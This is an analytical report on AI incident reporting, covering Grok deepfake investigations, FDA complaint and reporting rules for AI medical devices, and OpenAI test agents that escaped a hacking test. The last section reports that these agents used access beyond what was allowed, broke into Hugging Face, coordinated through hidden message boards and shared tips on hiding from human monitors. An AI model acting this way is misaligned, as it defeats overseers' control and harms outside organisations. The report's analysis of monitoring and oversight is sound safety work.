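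This is partly right. A man who asks a chatbot to undress a classmate in an image knows what he is doing, and punishing him may deter others. Some users did look for ways around the safeguards, and no image generator refuses every bad request. When WIRED tested rival products with prompts that Grok had accepted, Google's Gemini refused one but carried out another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

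AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to produce the images, so hacking does not explain the surge. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused requests similar to those in the Reuters test, according to dev.ua, so refusing them was technically possible. Virginia alleges that xAI chose weak safeguards to attract users and that its published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent". In the state's view, limiting the tools to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". No court has yet ruled on those claims, but X's restrictions show that it could sharply reduce the images on its public account within days.

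Suspending users would also have been slow. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 people. Not all had asked for sexual images, but more than half the images showed people in minimal attire, so those requests probably came from thousands of accounts rather than a few determined abusers. Users and the company can both be responsible, but only the company could change how Grok responded to later requests.

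In a class action filed in March, teenagers from Tennessee argue that a model able to make sexual images of adults "cannot be prevented" from making them of minors, according to Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk’s xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026). This is too strong as a technical claim, because age filters can stop many such images. But filter errors still matter at this scale, since a filter that caught 95% of 23,000 images would let through more than 1,000. A model that refuses to sexualise any photo of a real person does not need to estimate the person's age.

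### The investigations in December 2026

| Authority | Main steps | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January; narrowed it on 14 October | Still open, with no finding on the images |
| European Commission | Ordered X on 8 January to keep all Grok records until the end of the year; opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act later that month | Undecided |
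| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry in February into X's use of personal data in the images | No known decision |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January; ordered xAI to stop on 16 January | No known penalty |

Ofcom has published the most about its progress. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and two weeks later it announced that its own researchers would test X and Grok. British law treats an AI image on a social network like any other post, as Katten's *Ofcom’s Investigations into AI Platforms* explains, but it does not cover some chatbots that people use privately. Ofcom could therefore pursue X for images that appeared under a woman's post, but it did not have the same power over xAI, which built Grok.

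In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X. The problem was unrelated to Grok, and X fixed it when told. To concentrate on illegal content, Ofcom set aside its questions about protecting children from harmful content without reaching a finding. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the remaining investigation also covers how X handles complaints. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It promised another update before the end of the year.

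After a request from Ireland's regulator in November, X confirmed that it had stopped training models on information about other people collected by its AI agent, Grok Bot, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). That does not settle the separate inquiry into the images.

According to BusinessWorld, California Attorney General Rob Bonta was still seeking confirmation in February that the conduct had stopped, and said xAI had deflected responsibility. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, knew of no further news from that investigation by 23 November, the day Virginia and Oregon sued. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law and will have to prove the number of violations at trial. The Washington State Attorney General and 34 colleagues had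 earlier asked xAI how it would end Grok's ability to make such images, delete existing ones, act against the users who made them, and let people on X decide whether Grok may edit what they post. The last measure would have let a woman protect all her photos on X at once, before anyone altered them.

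## AI medical devices: complaint files and mandatory reports

Federal rules in the United States require makers of medical devices to review every complaint about a device, decide whether to report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and keep a record of the decision. The same rules apply to hip implants and to software that uses AI to read scans. Device makers therefore have much less choice than the companies in the earlier cases, which could mostly decide how to review a complaint and whether to write down their reasons.

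The FDA receives many warning signs under these rules, but the reports often leave the cause unclear. The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, before its maker added AI to it in 2021. The agency has received at least 100 since then, and nobody has established whether the AI hurt anyone.

### How a complaint becomes a report

Part 803 of the FDA's regulations covers reports to the agency, and Part 820 covers a device maker's quality system, including its complaint files. Since 2 February 2026, Part 820 has relied largely on ISO 13485, an international standard that the FDA considers substantially similar to its old rules.

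The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016), the agency's guide to Part 803, defines a complaint broadly as any written, electronic or spoken message alleging that a device on the market is deficient in safety, reliability, performance or similar qualities. A complaint can arrive as a phone call, a sales representative's report, a scientific article or a lawsuit. The official definition now comes from ISO 13485.

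The old quality rules required each maker to designate a unit to review complaints. The FDA's guide still describes that unit, and a maker would be wise to keep it, because Part 803 requires written procedures for deciding which events to report. The current rule on complaint files, *Control of records* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires a maker to record its review, evaluation and investigation of any complaint that a device, its label or its packaging may have failed to meet specifications. A maker that has already investigated a similar complaint may skip a second investigation, but it must record why. For each complaint that the maker investigates or must report, the file includes the date the complaint arrived, the device's identifying code, the complainant's contact details, the problem, any correction and any reply.

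A manufacturer must report an event when information from any source "reasonably suggests" that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. That information can be an opinion, so a surgeon's suspicion may be enough. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The device does not have to malfunction, because poor design, a confusing label or a user's mistake can also contribute to an injury.

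A malfunction is reportable even if it harms no one, as long as a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury, and the maker must assume it will recur. The FDA considers such harm "likely" if the chance of it is "not remote". Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the maker must report every later case of it, generally until two years pass without further harm or the maker can show that the danger is remote. Part 803 therefore covers many near misses, for which none of the AI laws sets a separate deadline.

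These invented complaints about a surgical navigation system show how the tests work:

| Complaint | Report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows an instrument several millimetres from its true position, but the surgeon notices before operating | Yes | The same malfunction could seriously injure the next patient |
| A surgeon misreads the screen and punctures an artery | Yes | A user's mistake with the device contributed to a serious injury |
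| A surgeon misreads the screen, nobody is hurt, and the device worked properly | No | The only problem was a user's mistake that caused no serious harm |
| A patient dies of pneumonia months later, and the maker's doctor concludes that the device played no part | No | A qualified person could reasonably rule the device out |

The maker has 30 calendar days to report, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, and must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. The 30 days start the day after any employee, even one in sales, learns enough to suspect a reportable event. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports. In the first case, the five days start only when a manager of technical staff, or someone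 who handles adverse events, realises, perhaps from a trend across many complaints, that action is necessary. If important facts emerge after the first report, the maker has another 30 days to send them.

Only someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a doctor, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, can decide that a device did not contribute to a death or serious injury. eCFR's *What are the requirements for establishing and maintaining MDR files or records* requires the maker to keep all documentation of how it decided whether an event was reportable. The maker must keep the file for two years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer, and FDA staff may read and copy it. Inadequate complaint handling was among the most common problems that inspectors found under the new quality rules between February and mid-April 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA official details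 top observations from QMSR inspections*.

Part 803 gives a device maker 30 days to report, much longer than the 72 hours the GDPR allows for a data breach. But the device maker has to report on much weaker suspicion than a provider probably would under the EU AI Act. A report under Part 803 is not an admission that the device caused harm.

### TruDi before and after AI

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, compared the FDA reports from before and after:

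| | Before AI | From late 2021 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 7 malfunctions and 1 injury | At least 100 malfunctions and adverse events |
| Average per year | About 3 | About 25 |
| People reportedly injured | 1 | At least 10 |

Most of the injuries after 2021 allegedly happened because TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

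Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology and went ahead despite a surgeon's warning. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. The 80% target, if it existed, would be hard to interpret without knowing what the company measured, because getting 80% of anatomical labels right is very different from showing the instrument in the right place 80% of the time.

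Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during surgery that went wrong, and that no credible evidence links TruDi or its AI to any injury. Integra is right that a report does not prove a cause, but its first statement goes too far. A manufacturer does not have to report an event just because its device was in use. It has to report only if it has reason to suspect that the device contributed to serious harm or malfunctioned dangerously.

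Acclarent says in court that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. This could affect who had to report, because distributors must keep complaint records but do not have a manufacturer's duty to report to the FDA. However, a company counts as a manufacturer if it sets the specifications for a device that another firm builds for it to sell. According to one lawsuit, an Acclarent representative watched the operation in which the patient's artery burst. If Acclarent was a manufacturer under the rules, its 30 days to report could have started that day, even if no one had written a complaint.

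### Why the reports do not show that AI was the cause

Reports about TruDi arrived roughly nine times as often after the AI update, but they do not show how many operations surgeons performed with the device. If surgeons used TruDi in three times as many operations and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would have risen ninefold without any change in safety. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one event, and many reports lack basic details.

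The alleged errors do not clearly match what the AI does either. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Tracking the instrument is a separate task that a navigation system must perform with or without AI. A wrong position on the screen could come from a badly aligned scan, a faulty sensor or an ordinary bug in the updated software. The AI could still have contributed, for example by marking an artery in the wrong place so that the surgeon misjudged how close the instrument was. The same surgeon performed both operations that led to the stroke lawsuits, which makes the device's effect even harder to isolate.

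To settle the question, investigators would need the software version and system log for each operation, including whether the AI features were on. They could then compare injuries per 1,000 operations with and without those features. But a company should investigate a ninefold rise in reports without waiting for that comparison, especially when the device guides instruments near the brain.

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen described alleged failures by Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors to detect abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that its device had missed only one, and attributed some of the others to how the data was displayed. It declined to explain each case fully. The FDA can inspect Medtronic's files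 to check those conclusions, but patients and researchers cannot.

### What researchers found in the FDA's database

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions.

A few products accounted for most of the 943 reports. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 and a blood glucose meter for 275. According to the paper, more than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories account for 776 reports, or 82%.

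The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. A product may have many reports because many people use it or because its maker reports diligently. Babic and colleagues contrast the glucose meter, where many of the reported malfunctions were users' mistakes, with a patient monitoring system that had only two reports, both for failing to send emergency alerts to the right people.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found reports for only 36 of 691 devices. Makers had recalled 39% of those 36 devices, compared with 4% of the rest. A report is therefore a useful warning, although the same fault can lead to both a report and a recall.

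The absence of reports is much less informative than their presence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. It found no FDA report for 29 of those 43. Adding safety notices from 18 European countries still left 22 recalled devices with no report or notice. Some of these gaps may come from the search, which matched product names. Many makers can also send the FDA grouped summaries of certain malfunctions, so one entry may stand for many events.

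The reports that do exist often lack the details that an investigator needs most. Babic and colleagues compared how often four fields were empty:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

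The counts in the paper imply 65% rather than 73% for the second row, which is still well above the figure for all devices. Without a date, an investigator cannot tell whether a problem began with a software update. Such updates are common. The 2026 review *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions.

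It is also hard to tell which reported problems involve AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) found that 25% of 429 reports about AI devices were possibly related to AI, and another 35% contained too little information to tell. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a separate study of 266 reports, in which 82% involved problems getting the AI the data it needed and only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. User mistakes were more common in the reports that involved harm. A company that investigates only its model would therefore miss many of the problems that harm patients.

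Some entries look wrong. Both deaths in Babic and colleagues' data involved users of the glucose meter, but one family said the death was unrelated to the device, and nothing suggested that the device was involved in the other. In a third case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The maker reported an injury, then traced the error to an analyst instead of the software. Babic and colleagues suggest that independent investigators should examine deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. That would make the database more accurate but delay the warning, and some patients might be hurt in the meantime. It would be better to keep the early report and require a clear correction once the maker knows more. The analyst's error also deserved a report, because the patient received a dangerously wrong result regardless of who caused it.

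### Failures that no single complaint can reveal

A report describes one event, but some AI failures are visible only across many patients. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have it. This severe miscalibration wouldn't be evident from any single patient's result, because one healthy patient is consistent with an 80% estimate.

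Accuracy can also fall when a hospital uses a device on people unlike those in its training data. Suppose a device that reads scans misses 10% of tumours in the patients its maker tested it on and 25% in a new group. Among 20 people with tumours in the new group, it would miss about five instead of two. Each miss would look like the occasional error that the label already warns about, so a doctor might not complain and the maker might not classify it as a malfunction. To detect the drop, someone has to compare the two groups' miss rates, and neither the complaint file nor the FDA's form requires that comparison. The same problem arises if a hospital's patients gradually change.

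Doctors may also stop using a tool that doesn't help them. They have no reason to file a complaint, so the maker and the FDA may never learn that the tool performs badly.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use a device. They also want makers to check whether similar patients get similar results. The updates would help with changes the maker knows about, but finding others would require hospitals to send back confirmed diagnoses for a sample of patients, including some the device had classified as healthy. This would add work for hospitals, but it would reveal a falling detection rate before enough people were harmed to produce a cluster of reports.

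### Which parts would work for chatbots

In the EU, reports of harm to patients from AI devices mostly go through device law instead of the AI Act. In the US, the FDA generally does not regulate general-purpose chatbots as medical devices, because companies do not sell them to diagnose or treat disease. But AI companies could copy parts of the medical device system without waiting for a law.

A written decision on each complaint is the easiest part of the device rules to copy. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to record who read Jane Doe's notice about her stalker, whether that person found the earlier ban, and why OpenAI did or did not act. For ordinary complaints, a reason code and a link to an existing investigation would be enough, much as device makers can rely on an earlier investigation of the same problem. For a complaint about a death, a serious injury or a threat, a named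 person with relevant expertise should write and sign the reasons, such as a pharmacist for wrong doses or a psychiatrist for delusions.

The device test's low bar of suspicion would also be valuable. In the earlier example, someone had a stroke after a chatbot advised them to stop taking a blood thinner. The draft guidance on the AI Act leaves it unclear whether the company must report this. Under the device test, it would have to, because the advice plainly may have contributed to the stroke.

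The reporting threshold would need to be adjusted for a product with so many users. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot each week and 0.25% of them die each year, about a third of the world average. Some 3,400 would die every day, nearly all for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The company should therefore report a death only if the conversations could plausibly have contributed to it, for example because they dealt with the medicine, symptoms or suicidal thoughts involved.

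Malfunctions are harder to define for a chatbot, because the device rules measure performance against specifications and an intended use, and a chatbot's makers offer it for almost anything. Even when a device has a defined use, people go beyond it. Macquarie University describes people who relied on a home heart monitor to detect heart attacks, which it was never meant to do.

A developer could use its published rules for the model as a partial specification. OpenAI's rules discouraged flattery, so the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the model more flattering, would have counted as a malfunction. The update reportedly supported users' delusions, so the chance that a repeat would contribute to a serious injury was not remote. Under the device rules, OpenAI would have had 30 days to report the malfunction, or five working days if it had to withdraw the update to prevent substantial harm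 to public health. A company could avoid reports by writing vaguer rules, so a regulator would have to set a minimum list, such as not encouraging suicide and not advising people to stop essential medicines.

Chatbot companies also cannot rely on trained reporters. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving devices within ten working days, and a surgeon can usually describe what the device did. Most chatbot users are alone when something goes wrong. The glucose meter is a closer comparison because people use it at home, and its maker often could not get more information. One user refused to help with troubleshooting and another never answered repeated messages, whereas a chatbot company has the conversation even if the user does not respond.

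The biggest practical obstacle is the volume of complaints, which would make a signed medical judgement on every chatbot complaint unworkable. OpenAI's Codex team was triaging more than 100 user reports a day in October 2025, so in ten days it handled more than the 943 FDA reports that Babic and colleagues found from a 14-year period. The comparison is rough, because device makers receive many complaints that they never report. Regulators would also struggle. Reuters' count comes to only about 290 reports a year on AI devices, yet the FDA unit that specialised in assessing the safety of these devices lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025.

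AI companies have an advantage over device makers because they know how many conversations each version of a model has had. They can compare complaints per million conversations before and after an update, which nobody could do from the TruDi reports. But they usually don't know what happened to the user afterwards. If each company offered a simple way to report suspected cases, doctors could tell them, and could pass on the patient's permission for the company to look up the conversation.

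## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on a German wiki

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In May and June, OpenAI's agents had filled a small German wiki with thousands of messages to each other. In both cases the people affected did not know at first whose agents they were dealing with.

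OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the tests continued. The company disclosed its role in the break-in one day after discovering it, but acknowledged the wiki incident only after Reuters reported on it. Lawyers disagree about whether EU law required a report on the break-in. California said its own law did not require one.

### The alert that did not stop the test

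In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. On-call responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. They also found the agents using an internal software server as a message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. The responders advised that the test could continue.

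OpenAI has not published their reasons. Agents in a hacking test have to attack something, so the activity may have looked like the test working as planned. But OpenAI wanted the agents to work separately and attack only their assigned targets. After the responders knew which test had set off the alert, they still had to ask whether that test allowed what the agents were doing.

Pausing a test can be worthwhile even when a break-in is unlikely. If, to use invented figures, a one-day pause costs $100,000 and a break-in at another company costs $20 million, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. On-call staff are badly placed to make this judgement alone, because researchers will complain about a paused test, while the possible victim doesn't know the test exists.

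The agents' activity crashed the server late on 4 July. After another alert the next day, responders found signs that someone had taken it over with administrator rights and opened a security incident. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw behind the takeover. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight GMT, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

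According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, so they treated the incident as a flaw in one piece of software. They blocked the known route and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board, but the agents set up a new one the day after testing resumed. The on-call responders had found the first message board eight days before the incident began. The leaders would probably have learned of it if they had searched for earlier alerts about the same server, just as a search for the stalker's email address should have shown OpenAI his earlier ban.

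Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In late August, the company was still reviewing how its staff had handled them.

### How OpenAI found out that its agents were the attackers

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its data.

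Hugging Face's post was in effect a complaint to whichever company had built the agent. Any developer running hacking tests at the time had a reason to check whether the agent was its own, and OpenAI had found a compromised server less than two weeks earlier. OpenAI could have searched its outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face, or asked whether any of its addresses appeared in Hugging Face's logs. Hugging Face told OpenAI on 20 July that one did, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face had already noticed it on the 17th.

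OpenAI learned of the attack through a separate alert. At 12:03 Greenwich time on 19 July, its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the same server. Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. The two companies realised that they were investigating the same attack, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

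In its original announcement that day, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) instead summarises OpenAI's position as being that it learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. Both accounts are partly right, because OpenAI found the trouble in its own network through an alert but needed evidence from Hugging Face to confirm that the harm had reached another company.

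OpenAI's account suggests what each group of staff lacked:

| Date | Group at OpenAI | What it did | What it apparently lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team that noticed agents exchanging messages | Observed the behaviour | A reliable way to alert the people who run incidents |
| 27 June | On-call security responders | Let the test continue | A rule on when to stop a test |
| 5 July | Leaders of the security incident | Had the server repaired; testing resumed two days later | Knowledge of the message board and what it meant |
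| 17 July | Staff who contacted Hugging Face | Asked about OpenAI's own data | Knowledge of what the test agents had done outside OpenAI |
| 19 July | Security responders | Began stopping the test | Knowledge of the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but it then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. To switch off a model quickly, a company needs a list of every version and where each one runs.

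On 28 July OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it was notifying the owners of those services directly. It had also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the models' behaviour.

### The revised response plan

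OpenAI concluded that agents can misbehave in ways that fit neither its safety categories nor its security ones. It is therefore adding rules on misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The additions will:

- define which behaviour staff must escalate, and how urgently, including attempts to cross a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and getting around another company's security
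- give staff a set way to triage and escalate a warning, whether it comes from automated monitoring or from an employee
- name the teams that must take part in the response
- settle who may pause work, isolate systems, order containment, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

Under these rules, finding the message board on 27 June should have led to escalation even though no outsider had yet complained. The rule on restarts may matter more, because in July the responders acted quickly once they opened an incident, and the break-in followed from the decision to resume testing. Whoever approves a restart should first see all earlier alerts about the same test, and should not be someone who is waiting for its results.

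OpenAI's automated monitors now check models' written reasoning and actions, and page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If those staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the 27 June responders got an alert too, so the instruction to pause is at least as important as the earlier warning.

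The rule will work only if false alarms are rare. Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that recognising bad behaviour in one run differs from raising useful alerts across millions. If a company monitors a hypothetical million runs a day and wrongly pages staff about one in 100,000, the staff face ten false alarms and up to five hours of checking each day. At one in 10,000, they face 100 false alarms and up to 50 hours of checking. They would then either pause tests constantly or start dismissing alerts after a glance.

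The published plan is vaguest about notification. It provides for deciding who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but sets no deadline. Without one, notice can come late, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) shows. After OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, it took a month to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A better rule would require a first notice within a day of a credible suspicion, sent to a security contact and followed by a phone call if nobody replies.

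### The moderator who deleted pages by hand

DseWiki is a mostly inactive German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting there on 24 May. The moderator noticed what looked like spam on 2 June and began removing it. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. When the moderator deleted pages, agents made backup copies and posted directions to the copies.

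The moderator spent tens of hours over six weeks deleting pages one by one every evening, according to Business Today (2026). The agents' edits stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst in early July. Willison presumes OpenAI had shut the agents down, but their tests may simply have ended.

Treating the messages as spam was reasonable. About half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody can choose such a name. Even a moderator who suspected the company would have had trouble finding anyone there to handle strange edits on another website. Developers whose agents can reach the internet should have a public contact address for website owners, monitored by someone who can look up the agents' activity. They could also include that address in the agents' web requests, as search engines do with the programs that index websites.

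The EU's official complaint channels would not have helped much either. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three. The general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. The second channel does, but it accepts complaints only from companies that build products on the models. The third is the whistleblower tool for insiders. A volunteer who cleans up after a developer's agents fits none of these channels, but can still write to the AI Office informally.

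### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, found the messages in late August. They linked the agents to OpenAI through the account names and server logs. Much of the logged activity came from Microsoft's cloud, where OpenAI runs some of its work. Reuters reported on 4 September that the researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit the site repeatedly after the episode.

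Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had learned of the episode weeks earlier and not disclosed it. Four others described resistance, including from legal advisers, to widening an internal review. According to The Insider's Russian summary of the story, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, OpenAI denied that lawyers had obstructed the investigation and said it had worked with outside experts and disclosed relevant incidents. The company also said the wiki had nothing to do with the Hugging Face attack and therefore did not belong in the report on it.

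The claims about resistance come from anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot check them. In both the Hugging Face and wiki cases, agents had found a way to exchange messages that OpenAI had not intended, and both happened during the same weeks. Anyone judging whether Hugging Face was an isolated accident therefore needed to know about the wiki. OpenAI's last argument is partly right, because a report on one break-in need not list every other problem. But if the wiki didn't belong in the August report, OpenAI needed to disclose it separately.

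On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". It said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found in training, testing or use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Without a standard, a company may reasonably be unsure what to publish and when, but it can still contact the owner of an affected website. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not been in touch.

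The way OpenAI sorted cases may explain part of the silence. In its July update, OpenAI separated accounts that its agents had entered from public services that they had merely used, and promised to notify owners in the first group. Anyone can edit an open wiki without breaking in, so a company that searches its logs only for security compromises will overlook people whose sites its agents have filled with junk.

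Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers soon identified at least 12 more websites. Volunteers kept finding others, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Volunteers can find only sites where the messages are public and still online. OpenAI could search its own records of outgoing traffic, so it would be far more informative if the company published a count and explained how it searched.

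### Whether OpenAI had to report either event

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, so Arnold and Llerena test the break-in only against the fourth, a model that deceives its developer. It sets three conditions:

| Condition in SB 53 | Hugging Face break-in, according to Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|
| The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Arguable; the agents cheated, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had hidden it |
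| This happened outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Arguably met; the test was for hacking in a closed environment, not for attacking a real company |
| It showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Hardest to meet; nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

California was more definite, saying the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, Pho reports. Deception is easier to argue in the wiki case because the messages included tips on hiding from human monitors, according to Fortune (2026). But thousands of unwanted edits on a programming site are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk than a break-in. No agent breakout so far has clearly met the definition, which the New York and Illinois laws share, according to Fischer and Presta.

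Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that, under the law, a developer doesn't have to report until it knows whether its model deceived it and what that implies about the risk of catastrophe. Finding this out is one reason to have reports. The break-in supports their criticism, because OpenAI had only preliminary findings when it announced the incident on 21 July.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the Act applies when a model escapes a closed test and affects real systems. Küsters thinks the exemption probably covers the Hugging Face break-in, whereas Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the break-in reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

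Herbosch's conclusion seems better for this case because one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, appears to have been on the market already, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. If only the internal research model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a much stronger claim to the exemption. That would be awkward because a developer's unreleased models are often its most capable and may run with fewer safeguards.

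It is also unclear whether a break-in counts as a serious incident. Nobody died, and the damage may not have been serious enough to meet the Act's definition. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks.

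The Code's five-day deadline was 25 July, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI found the link. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that OpenAI informed the Commission before going public on 21 July, well before that deadline. It is less clear whether an earlier deadline had already passed. On 5 July OpenAI found that its own server had been taken over, and it seems to have known that test agents were responsible. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The AI Office could hardly have prevented the break-in with a day's notice, but someone at OpenAI would have had to gather the earlier alerts to write the report.

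The wiki incident probably did not qualify as reportable under the Act or the Code. The moderator lost many hours, but that is not serious harm to property, and it is disputed whether any of the agents' actions amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI reported the incident anyway. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report and was looking into it, according to The Brussels Times. It is unclear whether OpenAI sent the report before or after the Reuters story.

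Data protection law does not depend on these arguments. As HSF Kramer explains, a personal data breach is reportable even if no human attacked anyone. Hugging Face would have had to report a breach of data it controlled. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

The AI Office has since moved from voluntary briefings to formal information requests. It sent the first to model developers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and can fine a company for a misleading answer. It found OpenAI's voluntary disclosure insufficient. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A good first report would have answered the first two questions,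 at least provisionally.

### Anthropic's disclosures from July to September

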